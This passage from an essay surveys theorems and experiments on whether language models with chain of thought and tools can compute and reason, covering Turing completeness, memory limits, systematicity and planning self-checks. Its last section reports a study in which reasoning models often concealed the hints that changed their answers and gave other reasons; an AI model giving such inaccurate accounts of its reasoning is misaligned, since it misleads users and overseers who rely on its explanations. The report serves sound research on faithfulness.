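The left side means that a transformer with t tokens can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The right side means that it can't solve any problem that needs much more than t squares of tape.

To prove the left side, Merrill and Sabharwal describe a transformer that writes one token for each step of the machine. The token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved, and the transformer never copies out the whole tape. To find the symbol the machine is now reading, the transformer uses one attention operation to add up all the moves so far, which gives the machine's position, and another to find the most recent token that records a write there. A shopkeeper could find an item's current price in the same way, by searching a log of price changes for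 the item's latest entry.

This transformer is somewhat idealised. Its attention picks out exact matches, which real attention only approximates, and it rescales numbers between layers in a slightly unusual way. Merrill and Sabharwal also concede that running a large model a polynomial number of times is probably impractical. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), which reviews this literature, credits Li and colleagues with showing that, even with finite precision, a chain of thought lets a transformer with a constant number of layers solve step-by-step problems that would otherwise need many more layers.

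A more serious caveat is that proving a suitable transformer exists doesn't show that training will find its weights. Merrill and Sabharwal say their positive results do not imply that a model can learn to use its working effectively. Impossibility proofs do apply to trained models, because if no transformer of a certain kind can solve a problem, no amount of training will produce one that does.

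### What happens when the window is full

*Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2021 proof by Pérez and colleagues that transformers are Turing complete, which means that they can carry out any procedure a Turing machine can, given unlimited time and memory. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that this proof and most others like it assume that the context window grows to hold everything the model has read and written, or that the model computes with numbers of more and more digits. The proofs therefore describe a series of ever larger models, one for each length of input, whereas a model in actual use is a single model with a context window of fixed size.

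What a fixed model can compute depends on what its harness does when the window is full. Many programming agents replace older text with a summary. Cui and colleagues prove that a system with no other memory can compute no more than a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It cannot, for example, check whether the second half of an arbitrarily long text repeats the first half. The window can hold only a limited number of different summaries, so for long enough texts, two different first halves must produce the same summary, and the system can no longer tell them apart.

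A different harness makes the same model more powerful. Cui and colleagues consider one that treats the text as a queue, so the model reads from the front and adds its output to the end. This gives the system working memory equal to the length of the input. If the harness lets the model read from and write to external memory that can grow, the system is Turing complete.

These limits also concern unlimited lengths. A window of a million tokens, with 100,000 possible tokens in each place, can be in 10^5,000,000 different states. A laptop is also technically a finite-state machine, because its memory is finite, but this is not a practical concern. The argument about summaries does matter in practice, because a summary of a few hundred words drops details, and the agent may not know which ones it will need later.

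### A universal computer made of prompts

Turing showed that a single machine can imitate any other Turing machine. This universal machine reads a description of the other machine from its tape and then follows it, much as a modern computer runs whatever program is in its memory. A system that can imitate a universal machine can therefore run any program, given enough time and memory.

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, did this with an existing model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, without changing its weights. The machine he chose has only 15 internal states and two symbols, 0 and 1. The tape was an external memory that stored values under names. Schuurmans wrote one prompt for each state. In state A, for example, the machine leaves the symbol it reads unchanged and moves right, then goes into state B if the symbol was 0 or stays in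 state A if it was 1.

On each cycle, a short program fetched the prompt for the current state, inserted the symbol at the current position and sent the prompt to the model. The model returned a line of instructions, such as which symbol to write and which prompt to fetch next, and the program carried them out. Schuurmans kept the program simple so that nobody could say it was doing the computing. To prove that the system worked, he only had to check that the model produced the correct output in all 29 situations that could arise.

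So the system can run any program, but the model does very little of the work. Each prompt began with worked examples and contained the possible replies and a test for choosing between them, so the model only had to repeat the right line. A table with 29 entries could replace the 540-billion-parameter model. Even this task was hard for the models of the time. Schuurmans reports that some failed, that he could not get reliable answers to "if this, then that, otherwise something else" instructions, and that the wording needed a lot of adjustment.

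### Why universality is a low bar

Rule 110, one of the simplest known universal devices, is a row of cells, each either on or off. At each step, a cell is on if it or its right-hand neighbour was on at the previous step, unless the cell and both its neighbours were all on. With a suitable starting pattern, which has to repeat endlessly in both directions, the row can carry out any computation, yet nobody thinks it is intelligent. Schuurmans considered using Rule 110 for his proof.

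Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) thought the external program in the 2023 system weakened the result, so in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* they did without the outside memory. Their procedure works on a single string of symbols. At each step the model reads the first two symbols and adds one or two more to the end, and then the first symbol drops off. With the right set of 2,027 rules this procedure is universal, and with a single prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly.

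Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the number of rules to 1,857 and then tested untrained networks with random weights. They trained only a kind of codebook, which translated the symbols going into and out of each network. Above a certain size, the random networks got every rule right. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a language model easier to program, because a person can ask for the behaviour they want in ordinary language, but that it isn't the source of the model's power to compute.

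This is an interesting way to think about training, but Lewandowski and colleagues take it too far. Critics have reported that language models cannot plan or reason logically. Lewandowski and colleagues reply that these failures cannot be due to inherent computational limits, because for any computable behaviour some prompt will produce it. This is correct in the sense of the theorem, but the same argument applies to Rule 110, a simple cellular automaton. Some starting pattern would make Rule 110 produce a plan, but whoever finds that pattern has to do the planning.

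Cui and colleagues point out that a system that can run Python programs is Turing complete whatever language model it uses. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* excludes this trivial case by allowing only tools that finish in time proportional to the length of their input. It still shows that for any Turing machine, there is an agent that computes the same thing.

So a pattern completer with tools can in principle carry out any procedure that a computer can. This will not persuade someone who thinks human thought goes beyond what computers can do, but that objection applies to every kind of AI, including systems with hand-built rules. For everyone else, the theorems remove one possible reason to deny that pattern completion with tools could amount to general intelligence.

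### Models whose memory cannot grow

In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues at Apple (2025) found that tools make a provable difference to what a model can do when its memory stays the same size however long the input is. State space models such as Mamba have this kind of memory. They are faster than transformers on long texts because they keep a running summary instead of looking back at every earlier token. Older recurrent networks also have fixed-size memory, as do transformers that can attend to only a fixed number of recent tokens.

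Malach and colleagues study tasks where the range of correct answers keeps growing as the problems get harder. More exactly, they fix a share α between 0 and 1 and count the fewest different answers that would cover that share of the problems. If the count grows without limit, they call the task "long-form generation". Examples include adding n-digit numbers and sorting longer and longer lists.

Their negative theorem covers a fixed-memory model that has only its chain of thought, or that can also call a tool once. On any task of this kind, the model is wrong at least 1 − α of the time beyond some level of difficulty. The proof works by counting memory states. The model's answer depends on its memory state just before it starts writing it, so the model cannot reliably give more different answers than it has states.

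A model with 20 bits of memory has 1,048,576 possible states. If it has to repeat a random string of seven digits, it can be right at most about 10.5% of the time, because there are ten million such strings. With ten digits, the limit is about 0.01%. More thinking doesn't help, because the thoughts have to pass through the same 20 bits. One call to a perfect tool doesn't help either. The tool may return a thousand-digit answer, but the model can't fit it in 20 bits to write it out.

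Repeated tool calls remove the problem. In the positive theorem, the model has an external memory with a pointer. It can read or write a symbol at the pointer, or move the pointer one place left or right. Malach and colleagues show how to construct training examples that teach a simple learner any long-form generation task a Turing machine can solve. After training on problems up to some size, the learner makes arbitrarily few errors on problems of every larger size.

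They obtain this guarantee by starting with a Turing machine that already solves the task and writing out its operation step by step, as a series of thoughts and tool calls. From these traces, the learner records what the machine does for each combination of internal state and symbol. There are only finitely many combinations, and longer problems repeat the same ones more times. Once the learner has seen all but the rare ones, it can therefore continue for as long as necessary.

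For Schuurmans's universal machine, the full list has 30 combinations, which is less to learn than the multiplication tables. A learner that had memorised the combinations could run any program someone put on the tape. But someone else has to solve each task first and turn the solution into traces, and the theorem does not cover tasks for which nobody has done this.

The negative theorem does not apply to ordinary transformers, because they can look back over the whole text and their memory grows with it. So the theorem does not show that today's leading models need tools. But once the text outgrows the context window and the harness starts to summarise it, the system has a fixed memory, as Cui and colleagues' result implies.

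### From five digits to a thousand

Malach and colleagues also trained small models to add, using written traces of the method children learn at school. The model moves two pointers to the last digits of the two numbers, reads a digit from each, adds them with any carry, writes down the result and moves left. At the end it reads its working backwards to produce the answer. After training on numbers of up to five digits, Mamba and an older kind of recurrent network called an LSTM added 1,000-digit numbers without a mistake.

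They ran the same test with other arrangements. One version of Mamba could call a calculator once, by writing out the whole sum. The model was perfect on five-digit numbers but could hardly add longer ones. The difficulty was presumably in copying both numbers into the call, because for a model with a small memory, copying a long number is as hard as adding one. Another version had to predict what the outside memory would return instead of reading it, and did badly even on five-digit numbers.

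The transformers did much worse than the theorems might suggest. Pythia, an ordinary transformer that the negative theorem does not cover, was trained on the same traces but failed to extend the method to longer sums. A sliding-window transformer also failed, although it counts as a fixed-memory model and, according to the positive theorem, some learner of that kind must succeed. After training on multiplication of numbers of up to ten digits by a single digit, it got only 25% right at 13 digits, while Mamba was still perfect at 1,000. A network can therefore fail to learn a method in a form that works on longer problems, even when it can represent the method and its training data describes the method perfectly.

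After training on Towers of Hanoi puzzles with up to eight discs, Mamba solved 49% of twelve-disc puzzles in the best of ten runs. A twelve-disc solution takes more than 385,000 tokens, and a single wrong token makes it incorrect. If errors are independent, even a 49% success rate requires fewer than two errors per million tokens.

Malach and colleagues also tried a more realistic task, repairing a program spread over many files. They trained Mamba and Pythia on about 100,000 recorded attempts from each of several agents. Some agents worked in stages, running the program after a few changes and then making more. Pythia did better on small programs when it learned from a capable existing agent's attempts. Mamba did better on programs larger than any in training, but only after learning from agents that worked in stages, which fits the theory. However, every program had the same fault, a variable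 that one part failed to pass to another, and the capable agent's instructions explained how to fix it. The results show that a model can usefully extend a method to larger cases, but not that it can work out which method to use.

### Whether tools add new abilities

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) make a more general argument that covers ordinary transformers. They wanted to explain why a code interpreter helps with mathematics and to prove that it is more than a convenience.

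Lin and Xu start from a worry about the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. On a theory they take from Wu and colleagues, this training only makes some of a model's existing lines of reasoning more likely and cannot create new ones. A model's "support" is the set of all texts it has a nonzero probability of producing in response to a prompt. A text with a probability of one in a trillion trillion is in the support but will never turn up in practice, so Lin and Xu also use "empirical support", which contains only texts with a probability of at least some threshold ε. They claim that adding a tool strictly enlarges the empirical support, so the model keeps everything it could do before and gains something new.

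For the new part, they imagine a problem whose solution includes the output of a random function H. Given any input, H returns a string of m bits that someone might as well have chosen by tossing coins, and it always returns the same string for the same input. A model with access to H just asks for the string. A model without it has to guess, and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If y is a complete solution, then

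q(y) = p(y) × 2⁻ᵐ,

where p is the probability that the model with the tool produces y, and q is the probability for the model without it. For m = 256, the factor is about one in 10⁷⁷. One can then choose a threshold between the two probabilities, so that y counts as possible with the tool and impossible without it.

The calculation is right, but it doesn't support Lin and Xu's conclusion about code interpreters. They describe H as an idealised version of hash functions such as SHA-256, which turn any file into a short string that looks random. SHA-256 is a published procedure made up of additions, shifts and simple logical operations on 32-bit numbers, repeated over 64 rounds for a short message. A model without tools could work through these steps in its chain of thought. It would need a great many tokens and almost any slip would ruin the result, but the chance of success has nothing to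 do with 2⁻²⁵⁶.

If H really were random, however, a code interpreter could not compute it either, because there would be no program to run. The proof works only if the tool contains information that the model lacks and cannot work out. Search engines meet this condition, since a model cannot work out by reasoning who won a match played after its training, and Lin and Xu extend their argument to search in an appendix. The proof has little force for interpreters and proof checkers, which mostly do things that the model could in principle do for itself.

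The claim that the model keeps everything it had also has a gap. Lin and Xu argue that a model with a tool can always choose not to use it, so any text it could have produced before is still possible. But that text may now be less likely, and its probability can fall below the threshold. A model that has learned to use the interpreter may rarely write out a long argument that it used to find. In their tests, the model failed a few problems with the tool that it had solved without it, although many more went the other way.

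### The cost in tokens

Lin and Xu seem to have seen the difficulty with hashes, because they go on to ask whether a model could get the same result by simulating the computation in words. In their second argument, they accept that it could and consider how many tokens it would need. Here they count strategies instead of exact texts, and treat two texts as the same strategy if they use the same basic algorithm. A strategy is feasible under a budget of B tokens if the model could carry it out in a text of at most B tokens, including the prompt, the model's own writing and everything that passes to and from the tool.

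A program that checks every number up to ten million takes a few dozen tokens to write, and extending the range to a hundred million adds one digit. Without a program, the model has to write out the check for each number in turn. So for any token limit, some problem is large enough that the written-out checks exceed the limit but the program still fits.

Testing whether a number is prime by writing out each division becomes impractical for a model as the number grows. Confirming that 1,000,003 is prime this way means dividing it by each of the 168 primes below 1,000. At perhaps 15 tokens per division, this takes about 2,500 tokens, which any current model could write. A twelve-digit number may require dividing by all 78,498 primes below a million, which would take more than a million tokens. A code interpreter can do the same divisions in well under a second.

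This argument is much better than the one about random functions, but it has limits. It counts strategies, and a problem may have more than one. Adding the whole numbers up to ten million one by one takes ten million steps, but a model that knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 can write down 50,000,005,000,000 almost at once. Also, the amount the model must write stays constant only if the data are already somewhere the program can reach. Lin and Xu mention solving 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns with a single command, but the equations have a million coefficients, and if the model had to type them in, it would use up the budget before the command ran.

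The budget argument makes precise the engineers' case for tools, which is that exact work takes fewer resources outside the network. It also explains why a result about resource use can look like a result about ability. A strategy that needs 200 million tokens is impractical for a model today, as it would be for a person with a pencil. This limit changes whenever context windows get longer or tokens get cheaper, so it is little evidence about whether the model has the right kind of mind.

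### Where the method comes from

In all these positive results, somebody supplied the method. Merrill and Sabharwal designed the weights of their transformer, Schuurmans wrote a prompt for every state of his machine, Lewandowski and colleagues trained the codebook on every rule it would need, and Malach and colleagues turned finished solutions into traces. Lin and Xu assume that a model with an interpreter will write the right program. The theorems establish that the combined system can follow any method a computer can, but not whether it can find a method for a problem that nobody prepared it for. That is a question about learning, and Cui and colleagues call for theory that addresses learning and limited resources directly.

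The range of problems a system can solve in principle has little to do with its intelligence. A machine that knows no mathematics could find a proof of any provable theorem by generating every possible text, shortest first, and passing each one to a proof checker. But with an alphabet of 50 characters, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of just 100 characters, so the search would take far too long to prove any interesting theorem. A language model with the same checker can't prove any theorem that this machine couldn't eventually prove. Its advantage is that it tries promising proofs early, and we can measure that advantage only by testing the model on new problems.

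## What deliberate reasoning is supposed to add

A model with tools can in principle carry out any procedure that a computer can, so a sceptic has to name something that people do when they reason and that such a model would fail to learn. The most common candidates are that people freely recombine what they know, direct their own thinking, and check it. Philosophers and computer scientists mostly put these forward as reasons why neural networks could never reason. They are more useful as predictions, because tests on current models could prove them wrong.

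### Recombining familiar parts

Anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used this fact, which they called systematicity, to argue against the kind of network that Rumelhart and colleagues were building.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) restates the argument. A symbolic system stores the first sentence as a relation with three places, I(a, b, c), where a, b and c stand for Ann, Bill and Claire. Any system that can do this already has the parts and the places, so it can also store I(b, c, a). It can infer that someone introduced Bill to Claire, using a rule that applies no matter who is in the first place. A network might instead represent the whole sentence as one pattern of activity, with no separate part for Ann. It may also have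 a pattern for the second sentence, but nothing in its design guarantees this.

Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of systematic behaviour, so a model that merely produced it would not have satisfied them. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker who had memorised all four would never make a mistake, but the list could just as easily have had three entries, so memorisation doesn't explain why every speaker has all four. Fodor and Pylyshyn also allowed that a network might be the hardware on which a symbolic mind runs, as *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) points out. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) also distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic representations.

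Someone judging a machine will care more about its behaviour than the explanation for it, but the explanation still matters because a test covers only a sample of the possible combinations. Unless the design guarantees that the machine can handle the rest, we have only the sample to go on.

Symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts an objection by the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, who imagined a Turing machine with separate symbols for John, Mary and loving. Its program might let it represent that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that such a program would need extra rules to block the second representation, so symbolic systems are at least systematic by default. That seems right, but it weakens the claim that networks can't be systematic to the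 claim that they aren't systematic by default.

Paul Smolensky, one of the authors of the 1986 chapter on reasoning with paper, accepted the challenge and showed how a network could meet it. His method gives each role in a sentence a list of numbers, or vector, r₁, r₂ or r₃, and gives each person a vector a, b or c. The network represents the sentence as

S = a⊗r₁ + b⊗r₂ + c⊗r₃,

where ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other to produce a grid. If the role vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, multiplying S by r₁ gives back a, because the other terms come to zero. So the network can recover who did the introducing without having a unit for Ann, and it can represent any rearrangement of the three people in the same way.

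In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), Smolensky argued that rules describe what connectionist networks do only at a higher level. At a lower level, many weak numerical constraints conflict with each other, so a network usually behaves as if it followed the rule but sometimes departs from it. He also thought it "far from clear" that networks had enough computational power for high-level tasks.

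If the sceptics are right, a network that has learned the parts will still fail on some combinations of them that people find no harder than the rest. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this in 2023 with a small transformer. They gave it examples from a made-up language in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations, such as "repeat the previous disc three times", then had it interpret new phrases. They reported in *Nature* that it generalised as systematically as people do, and that this answered Fodor and Pylyshyn.

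Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the same network on more phrases. Of 100 random ones, it got 51 right no matter which word stood for which colour, and got 25 wrong every time. On one phrase, its accuracy was 62% when green was the colour it had seen least and 16% when yellow was. It could learn a word that meant repeating something between two and eight times, as in its training, but not one that meant repeating it nine times, or just once. They did not test people on these new cases, but anyone who could repeat a disc eight times could almost certainly repeat it nine times.

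Other small networks do worse when the parts of a problem affect each other. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, trained transformers to turn one grid of digits into another by shifting rows and columns and rotating blocks. Their largest model solved 79.6% of ordinary new problems, but only 55.3% of those in a set where moves often hid or cancelled each other's effects, and 15.8% of the hardest problems in that set. When Qi and colleagues limited the interactions, performance recovered.

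These networks have fewer than 100 million weights and learned a single task, so they are poor evidence about large language models. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that large models recombine ideas about as well as people when we hold both to the same standard. A model can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, a combination its training text is unlikely to contain. People are also less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. They judge the logic of an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion, as language models do. Griffiths and colleagues still see a gap, since a misspelling or a change of tone can alter a model's behaviour unexpectedly, but they think it is smaller than ever.

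The remaining gap appears mostly when many steps depend on each other. *Composition Collapse* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, all the facts it needed and kept only the cases in which it answered every sub-question correctly. The model still failed to combine the answers 88.9% of the time. Larger models can handle more levels. According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), leading models had no trouble with rules that branched at two levels, but they made mistakes when there was an exception to an exception to an exception.

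Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, designed a task whose depth they could control exactly. A hidden formula consists of a long series of clauses. Each clause is true when three particular switches out of twelve are on, and a further switch determines whether the clause counts. The output is 1 if an odd number of the counted clauses are true, and otherwise 0. The model sees the clauses up to some point, along with 32 examples of inputs and outputs, and has to find the next clause. It can do this by computing the known clauses for each example, removing their effect from the output, and checking which of the 220 possible sets of three switches explains the rest.

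Without tools, the commercial model Sol 5.6 solved all ten problems that had 15 known clauses, and its rival Opus 4.8 solved six. Each solved three of the 100 problems that had 127. When the models could write and run programs, Sol solved all 50 of the 127-clause problems it tried, and Opus solved 49.

The amount of work explains much of what looks like a dramatic failure to combine familiar steps. With 127 clauses, about 64 count in each example, so the full calculation involves about 2,000 of them. Someone who got each one right 99.9% of the time and never went back to correct mistakes would finish without an error about one time in seven.

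The successful programs are also evidence about systematicity. A program that loops over every clause and example states the rule once, using variables, and applies it to any number of cases. So the models evidently had the general rule that Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking for, at least in a form they could write down, but they could not apply it thousands of times in a row without help.

### Deciding what to do with a tool

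An interpreter helped those models only because they could use it properly. Something has to put the problem into a form that a tool can handle, choose the tool, notice when the result is wrong, and decide when to stop. A tool can't supply the judgement needed to use it, so a sceptic may conclude that pattern completion combined with tools still lacks the most important part of reasoning.

The online essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that a general intelligence has an "outer cognitive loop", which lets it rely on a learned habit only after deciding that the habit suits the situation, and that language models have no such loop. On this view, a model told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked for 3 + vulpnftj answers 2 by fitting the new word into a ready-made template for sums with unknowns. Its more impressive abilities are larger templates with more blanks, and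 it cannot make a template it lacks. The essay predates reasoning models, and its account of what happens inside a model was speculative even then.

If a second program decided when to use the first, something would have to decide when to trust the second, and so on without end. Extended this way, the control argument may seem to prove that no collection of tools could ever be enough. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a similar regress in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the theory that people must always think about how to act before they can act intelligently. People can also think well or badly, so they would first have to think about how to think, and they could never begin.

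People do begin, so at some point they must respond sensibly to a situation without reasoning about how to respond. Ryle regarded this skill as a form of knowing how. The regress therefore supports the defenders of pattern completion more than the sceptics. Control must eventually depend on a process that produces good choices without deliberation, and learned recognition is the obvious candidate in both people and machines.

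This shows that pattern completion could do the controlling, but not that models do it well. If the control argument is right, a model will frame problems and choose tools sensibly when the problems resemble its training data, and badly when they don't, even if it could carry out the right plan once someone explained it. GPT-4 behaved this way in Kautz's experiments, setting up some puzzles correctly only after Kautz explained how.

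Koplow and colleagues provide newer evidence by separating the program from the act of running it. They let two small reasoning models solve a problem with 31 clauses by writing code, then gave them the next problem without an interpreter. The models still had the successful program in context and three chances to revise their answers, but neither got above 0.4%, which is no better than guessing. So the models specified the steps and the interpreter carried them out. With 127 clauses, the larger model often needed to run only one program. The smaller one had to run its code, look at the result and correct the code several times, which is a modest example of noticing a mistake and acting on it.

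But this task makes control easy. The prompt describes how the formula works, there is only one tool, and an experienced programmer would immediately know what to write. The task tests whether a model can turn a clear description into a program, but hardly tests whether it can find the right description of a messy problem.

### Checking without help

The third candidate, self-checking, has the longest experimental record, much of it from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. The group's favourite test is Blocksworld, an old planning problem in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time, always from the top of a stack. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) explains that this simple problem is demanding because the planner has to keep track of the stacks over many steps and recover when one move makes a later one impossible. A variant called Mystery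 Blocksworld has the same structure but gives the actions and conditions unhelpful names, so that a model can't rely on what it has read about blocks.

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) found that having GPT-4 criticise its own solutions made the results worse in almost every case. Many people had expected self-criticism to improve a model's plans, since checking an answer is usually easier than finding one, but the researchers doubted that it would help a system that mostly retrieves likely text. They had GPT-4 propose solutions and then judge them, for up to 15 rounds, on planning problems, map-colouring problems and the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The results got worse largely because GPT-4 rejected so many correct solutions. When an ordinary program did the checking, the results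 improved substantially.

The quality of the feedback made little difference. Most of the improvement remained when Stechly and colleagues gave the model no feedback and repeated the question until the program accepted an answer. Repeating the question helps because each attempt is another chance to be right. If a model is right 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of 15 attempts will be right about 96% of the time, and a perfect checker will find it.

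An imperfect checker can also help. Suppose that each attempt is right with probability p, and that the checker accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. If the model keeps trying until the checker accepts something, the accepted answer is right with probability

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

When a equals b, the chance that an accepted answer is right is still p, so the checking achieves nothing. When p is 50%, a is 90% and b is 10%, that chance rises to 90%. The model therefore doesn't have to be a reliable judge, as long as it accepts right answers clearly more often than wrong ones.

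Kambhampati's group concluded that models should propose ideas and leave the checking to other programs, an arrangement they call LLM-Modulo and set out in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati defends it on the grounds that an outside verifier can guarantee that the final plan is correct. This is close to Kautz's view that a model with tools is enough, but it requires a sound checker, which exists for Blocksworld but not for choosing a career or writing a history of Portugal.

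The group's results implied that models would gain little or nothing from criticising themselves without an outside checker. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) soon contradicted this on the same kind of problem, using models from October 2024 and no outside checker. Self-criticism raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on small Blocksworld problems from 49.8% to 89.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68% to 89.5%. With five Gemini votes on each plan, the score was almost as high as with a perfect checker.

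Much of the improvement came from the instructions. Bohnet and colleagues told the model to go through the plan one action at a time, state what each action required, and write out the resulting position. The model therefore made a series of small, easy judgements instead of relying on a general impression that the plan looked right. A weaker model, Gemma-2 27B, gained nothing on Blocksworld, so the method also needs a model that gets the small judgements right. The researchers had decided how the model should check the plan, so part of the control again remained with people.

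Reasoning models do without such instructions. A 2024 study by Kambhampati's group, summarised in *Confidently Wrong*, found that the first of them, OpenAI's o1, still did much worse on harder versions of Mystery Blocksworld. Later models improved quickly. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models without tools on 360 new problems from eight kinds of planning task. Some of the Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks, whereas the usual tests have at most five. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planning program, given half an hour per problem, solved 234.

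The planning programs needed far less computing power, and the model's advantage depended on the task. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 sandwich-making problems, while the best planning program overall solved 23. On the 45 problems about planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 and the same program solved 31. Results also vary among other recent models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% without help on four older planning tests, including Mystery Blocksworld, while GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with a planning system.

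Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name with a random string, which tests systematicity as well as planning. This doesn't affect a conventional planner, because it uses only the problem's structure. GPT-4.1 dropped from 20 solved problems to none, and GPT-5 from 205 to 152. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped only from 245 to 231. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight tasks from their structure, so it may have remembered something useful about those. But on the four it never recognised, it still solved 134 problems, down from 141, so memory can't account for most of its success.

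Changing the names used in a planning problem can still make a model much less likely to solve it. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the conditions in Blocksworld, and a model's success rate fell from 67.5% to 40%, mostly because it proposed more malformed or impossible actions. This weakness is smaller in the newest models in Corrêa and colleagues' comparison, but it remains.

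A high planning score is only indirect evidence of self-checking. Corrêa and colleagues used a separate program to check which plans worked, and Gemini failed to solve 115 of the problems. The score doesn't show whether Gemini usually detected its bad plans. If it did, it could have warned a user or tried again. If it didn't, anyone relying on it would still need the outside verifier that Kambhampati recommends.

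### How a pattern completer learns to deliberate

Defenders of pattern completion answer all three arguments by arguing that reasoning models already deliberate. These models break problems down, try different approaches and check their work, all by repeated pattern completion.

Even before reasoning models, writing out the steps improved language models' answers. *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down* (Reese, 2023) describes how Michal Kosinski of Stanford University and two colleagues gave OpenAI's models questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In one, the lilies on a lake double every day and cover it in ten days, and the question is when they covered half of it. Many people say five days, but the answer is nine. Fewer than 40% of the human participants got such questions right. GPT-3 got fewer than 5% right and gave the tempting answer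 about 80% of the time. When the prompt added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem", GPT-3 always worked in steps, its accuracy rose to about 30%, and its tempting answers fell to about 25%. GPT-4 reached nearly 80% accuracy by reasoning in steps.

The instruction changed nothing in GPT-3's weights, so the improvement came from how the model used what it had already learned. The newest models in the study also outperformed people when the researchers prevented the models from writing out steps. Kosinski takes this as a sign that the models' intuitions may be better than ours. Their training data may also have included many versions of the lily puzzle, which is well known.

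GPT-3 needed a prompt telling it to reason step by step. Reinforcement learning can make this a habit without anyone marking which sentences are good reasoning. Suppose a model checks its result in 10 out of every 100 attempts at some kind of problem, and succeeds 60% of the time when it checks and 40% when it doesn't. Six of its 42 successes will then include a check. If developers train the model to imitate only its successful attempts, it will check about 14% of the time in the next round. Each round multiplies the odds of checking by 1.5, so after ten rounds the model checks in more than 85% of its attempts. Real methods also make unsuccessful attempts less likely, but the principle is the same, and it applies equally to backtracking or any other habit that leads to more correct answers.

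In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained with rewards only for correct final answers and for using the right format. As training went on, the model wrote longer chains of thought and began to reconsider earlier steps, though nobody had shown it examples of this.

Training can strengthen a habit only if the model already shows it occasionally, because multiplying odds of zero by 1.5 still gives zero. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) points out that theories of this training usually assume the original model has a small chance of reasoning correctly. That chance shrinks quickly on long problems. If a model gets through each of 20 stages half the time, it will finish only about one attempt in a million. That gives it almost nothing to learn from, so it helps to build up from shorter problems.

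Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues found a similar effect in a 2025 study, *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They gave two small models the same reinforcement learning on an arithmetic game, and one improved far more than the other. The better learner already tended to check its work and backtrack. The other model caught up when the researchers showed it examples of these habits before the training, even if the examples ended in wrong answers, so the habits seem to have mattered more than correct solutions. These habits ultimately come from people, whose proofs, forum posts and corrected homework appear in the training text.

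A reasoning model's text often meets the definition of deliberate reasoning. But a text can look like deliberation without being what produces the answer.

### Whether the written reasoning does the work

In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and examined the cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the rest, the models gave other reasons, which could not fully explain their answers.

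People also give inaccurate accounts of their reasons. In a 1970s experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by its quality and never mentioned its position. So an inaccurate account of one's reasons doesn't show an inability to reason, but it is a good reason not to treat a chain of thought as a transcript of how a model reached its answer.

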